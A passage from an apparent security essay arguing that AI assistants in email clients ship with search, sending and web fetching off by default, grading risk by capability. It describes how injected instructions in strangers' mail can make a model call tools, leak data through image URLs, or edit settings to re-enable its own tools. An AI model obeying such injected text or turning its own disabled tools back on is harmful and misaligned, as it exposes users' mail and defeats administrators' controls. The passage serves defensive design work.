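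| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Searches the employee's mail and files, including mail from strangers | The organisation's administrators | Withdraws the service from the employee, while the code stays on Microsoft's servers |
| ServiceNow agent discovery, November 2025 | On | The customer | Stops agents from finding one another, but each keeps its own tools |
| OpenClaw's container for shell commands, 2026 | Off | The person who runs the agent | Lets shell commands run outside the container |

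Microsoft made opposite choices for the Windows features and Copilot. It warns about prompt injection in its documentation for the Windows features, and an administrator has to enable them for the whole computer. Copilot began with broad access to the employee's data. In autumn 2025 Microsoft also announced that it would automatically install the Copilot app on many Windows computers that had its desktop Office programs, unless administrators opted out. The European Economic Area was exempt. Microsoft may have treated the two differently because an agent that clicks and types on a computer looks dangerous, while searching looks like something the product already did.

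Two protections, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and OpenClaw's container, were off by default at launch. OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for a small number of people at high risk. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry data out. This is the right kind of control because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. But ordinary users, who are the least likely to know that such a mode exists, did not get its protection. Most of the open-source programs that run MCP tools also ask for no approval by default.

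Mozilla's switch for Firefox also covers future AI features, so a user who has refused them once does not have to refuse them again after each update. The maker of an email client could copy this with little effort.

### What "off" has to mean

Some ways of switching a feature off protect the customer more than others. Hiding the button protects the least. If a link, a keyboard shortcut or a background task can still start the assistant, a stranger's text can still reach the model and the tools' scores stay the same. SearchLeak began with a link, so hiding Copilot's button would not necessarily have stopped it.

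Telling the model not to use a tool is hardly better, because an injected instruction may override the request. The switch has to work in ordinary code, which leaves the tool out of the model's input and refuses any call to it. Both steps are necessary, since a model can output a call to a tool it has not been shown. When sending is switched off this way, its effort value returns from 1 to 4, because only the logged-in user can reach it.

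Removing a feature's code protects more than disabling it, because removal also eliminates ordinary bugs in that code. CM-7's first enhancement accepts either. Against prompt injection, the difference is small as long as the feature stays off, so the maker has to ensure that the model cannot turn it back on. An agent that can edit the program's settings file could re-enable its own tools. Agents often have that access in editors and operating systems, so removal or a setting that only an administrator can change is safer there.

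### A graded default

These documents and the measurements point to defaults that become stricter in steps as the potential gain to an attacker increases. The email client would ship with text-only help on, so the assistant could summarise or explain an open message and help with a draft. It could read only what the user had opened or selected, and it would send nothing to the model's provider until the user asked for help. Searching the mailbox and shared folder would be off until the user or the organisation's administrator enabled it. Sending messages and fetching web pages would have their own switches, also off.

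The table adds one capability at a time. The figures use the scales and counts from the four-version example and apply when replies appear as plain text, without images or links that load automatically.

| Capability added | At release | Method sum | Routes for data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with text the user has opened or written | On | 6.00 | 0 |
| Searching the mailbox and the shared folder | Off | 11.25 | 0 |
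| Sending mail | Off | 15.00 | 4 |
| Fetching web pages | Off | 20.00 | 12 |

Plain-text display is part of the default. Without it, if a user selected a stranger's message and a private one together, the private one could leak through an image URL.

The case for keeping outward actions off is strong, because enabling even one creates routes for data to leave. The case for keeping search off is less clear. With outward actions off, there are no known routes even if search is on, and Meta's rule allows that combination. But the maker may have missed a route, and Microsoft overlooked several in Copilot. A missed route would expose the whole mailbox if search is on, but only the few messages the user selected if it is off. A maker that has tested its display thoroughly could reasonably ship with search on. It could also ship the more limited search that runs once, before the model reads anything.

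Even when sending is turned on, the user should confirm each message. In an organisation, users should choose only within the limits their administrator sets, so that one employee cannot enable sending for an account full of clients' records.

Extensions would need the same treatment, so the client would ship with no MCP servers connected, and an administrator would approve each server and version, as in CM-7's fifth enhancement. Updates should also preserve these settings. An update that enables sending for everyone changes the attack surface as much as a new release does, and it overrides the choice of customers who had decided against it.

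### The case against it

An assistant that can only produce text loses most of its appeal. People want it to find the delivery date and reply to the supplier, and summarizing a message they already have open saves them little time. The experiments on smaller tool sets show that hiding tools can stop an agent from finishing many ordinary tasks unless the tools are selected well. Even good selection can't help a user whose email client has sending turned off, so some customers will find the graded default worse. The argument for that default is that users can end the inconvenience by changing one setting, but a mailbox leak can't be undone.

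Permission prompts are a weaker safeguard than they look, because people who see many of them learn to click "allow". If a user catches 80% of harmful requests, which is generous for somebody in a hurry, an attacker who can trigger ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This is a good argument against relying on confirmation alone, and it favours the graded default, since a tool that is off produces no prompts. Once the tool is on, the client could ask only when a message goes to somebody the user has never written to, which would make prompts rare enough to read. An attacker could still use the assistant to mislead a colleague without triggering a prompt, so the maker would have to weigh that gap against the benefit of fewer prompts.

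Customers seldom look for settings, which is probably the main reason assistants ship with everything on. This habit also explains why ServiceNow's customers had linked agents without knowing it. A maker can reduce the problem by offering a capability when it becomes relevant. If the user types "find the contract from March", the client can explain that search is off and offer to enable it. The offer has to come from code that reads only what the user typed. If the model could trigger it after reading a message, a stranger could write an email that makes the client ask for permission to send mail, and the request would have the client's own authority.

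Reviewers comparing two email clients will prefer the one whose assistant does more on the first day, so a maker that ships with tools off may lose customers to one that ships with them on. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act should narrow that advantage for installed software sold in Europe, because both makers will need a secure default configuration. The Act will have less effect on products that run in a browser, as many assistants do, and none on sales outside Europe. Large customers can also apply some pressure by refusing products that lack separate switches.

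A more sceptical objection is that an off switch only moves the blame to the customer. The maker knows that many customers will enable sending, and when an attack succeeds it can point to the setting they changed. Some vendors do behave this way, and a default does not replace work on the tool itself, as Howard said of Windows features in 2003. The default still reduces harm. If an attacker sends a hostile email to 100,000 users and one in ten has enabled sending, the attacker can steal nothing through the sending tool from the other 90,000. The 10,000 who enabled it need the confirmation step, the address lists and the testing as much as if sending had been on from the start.
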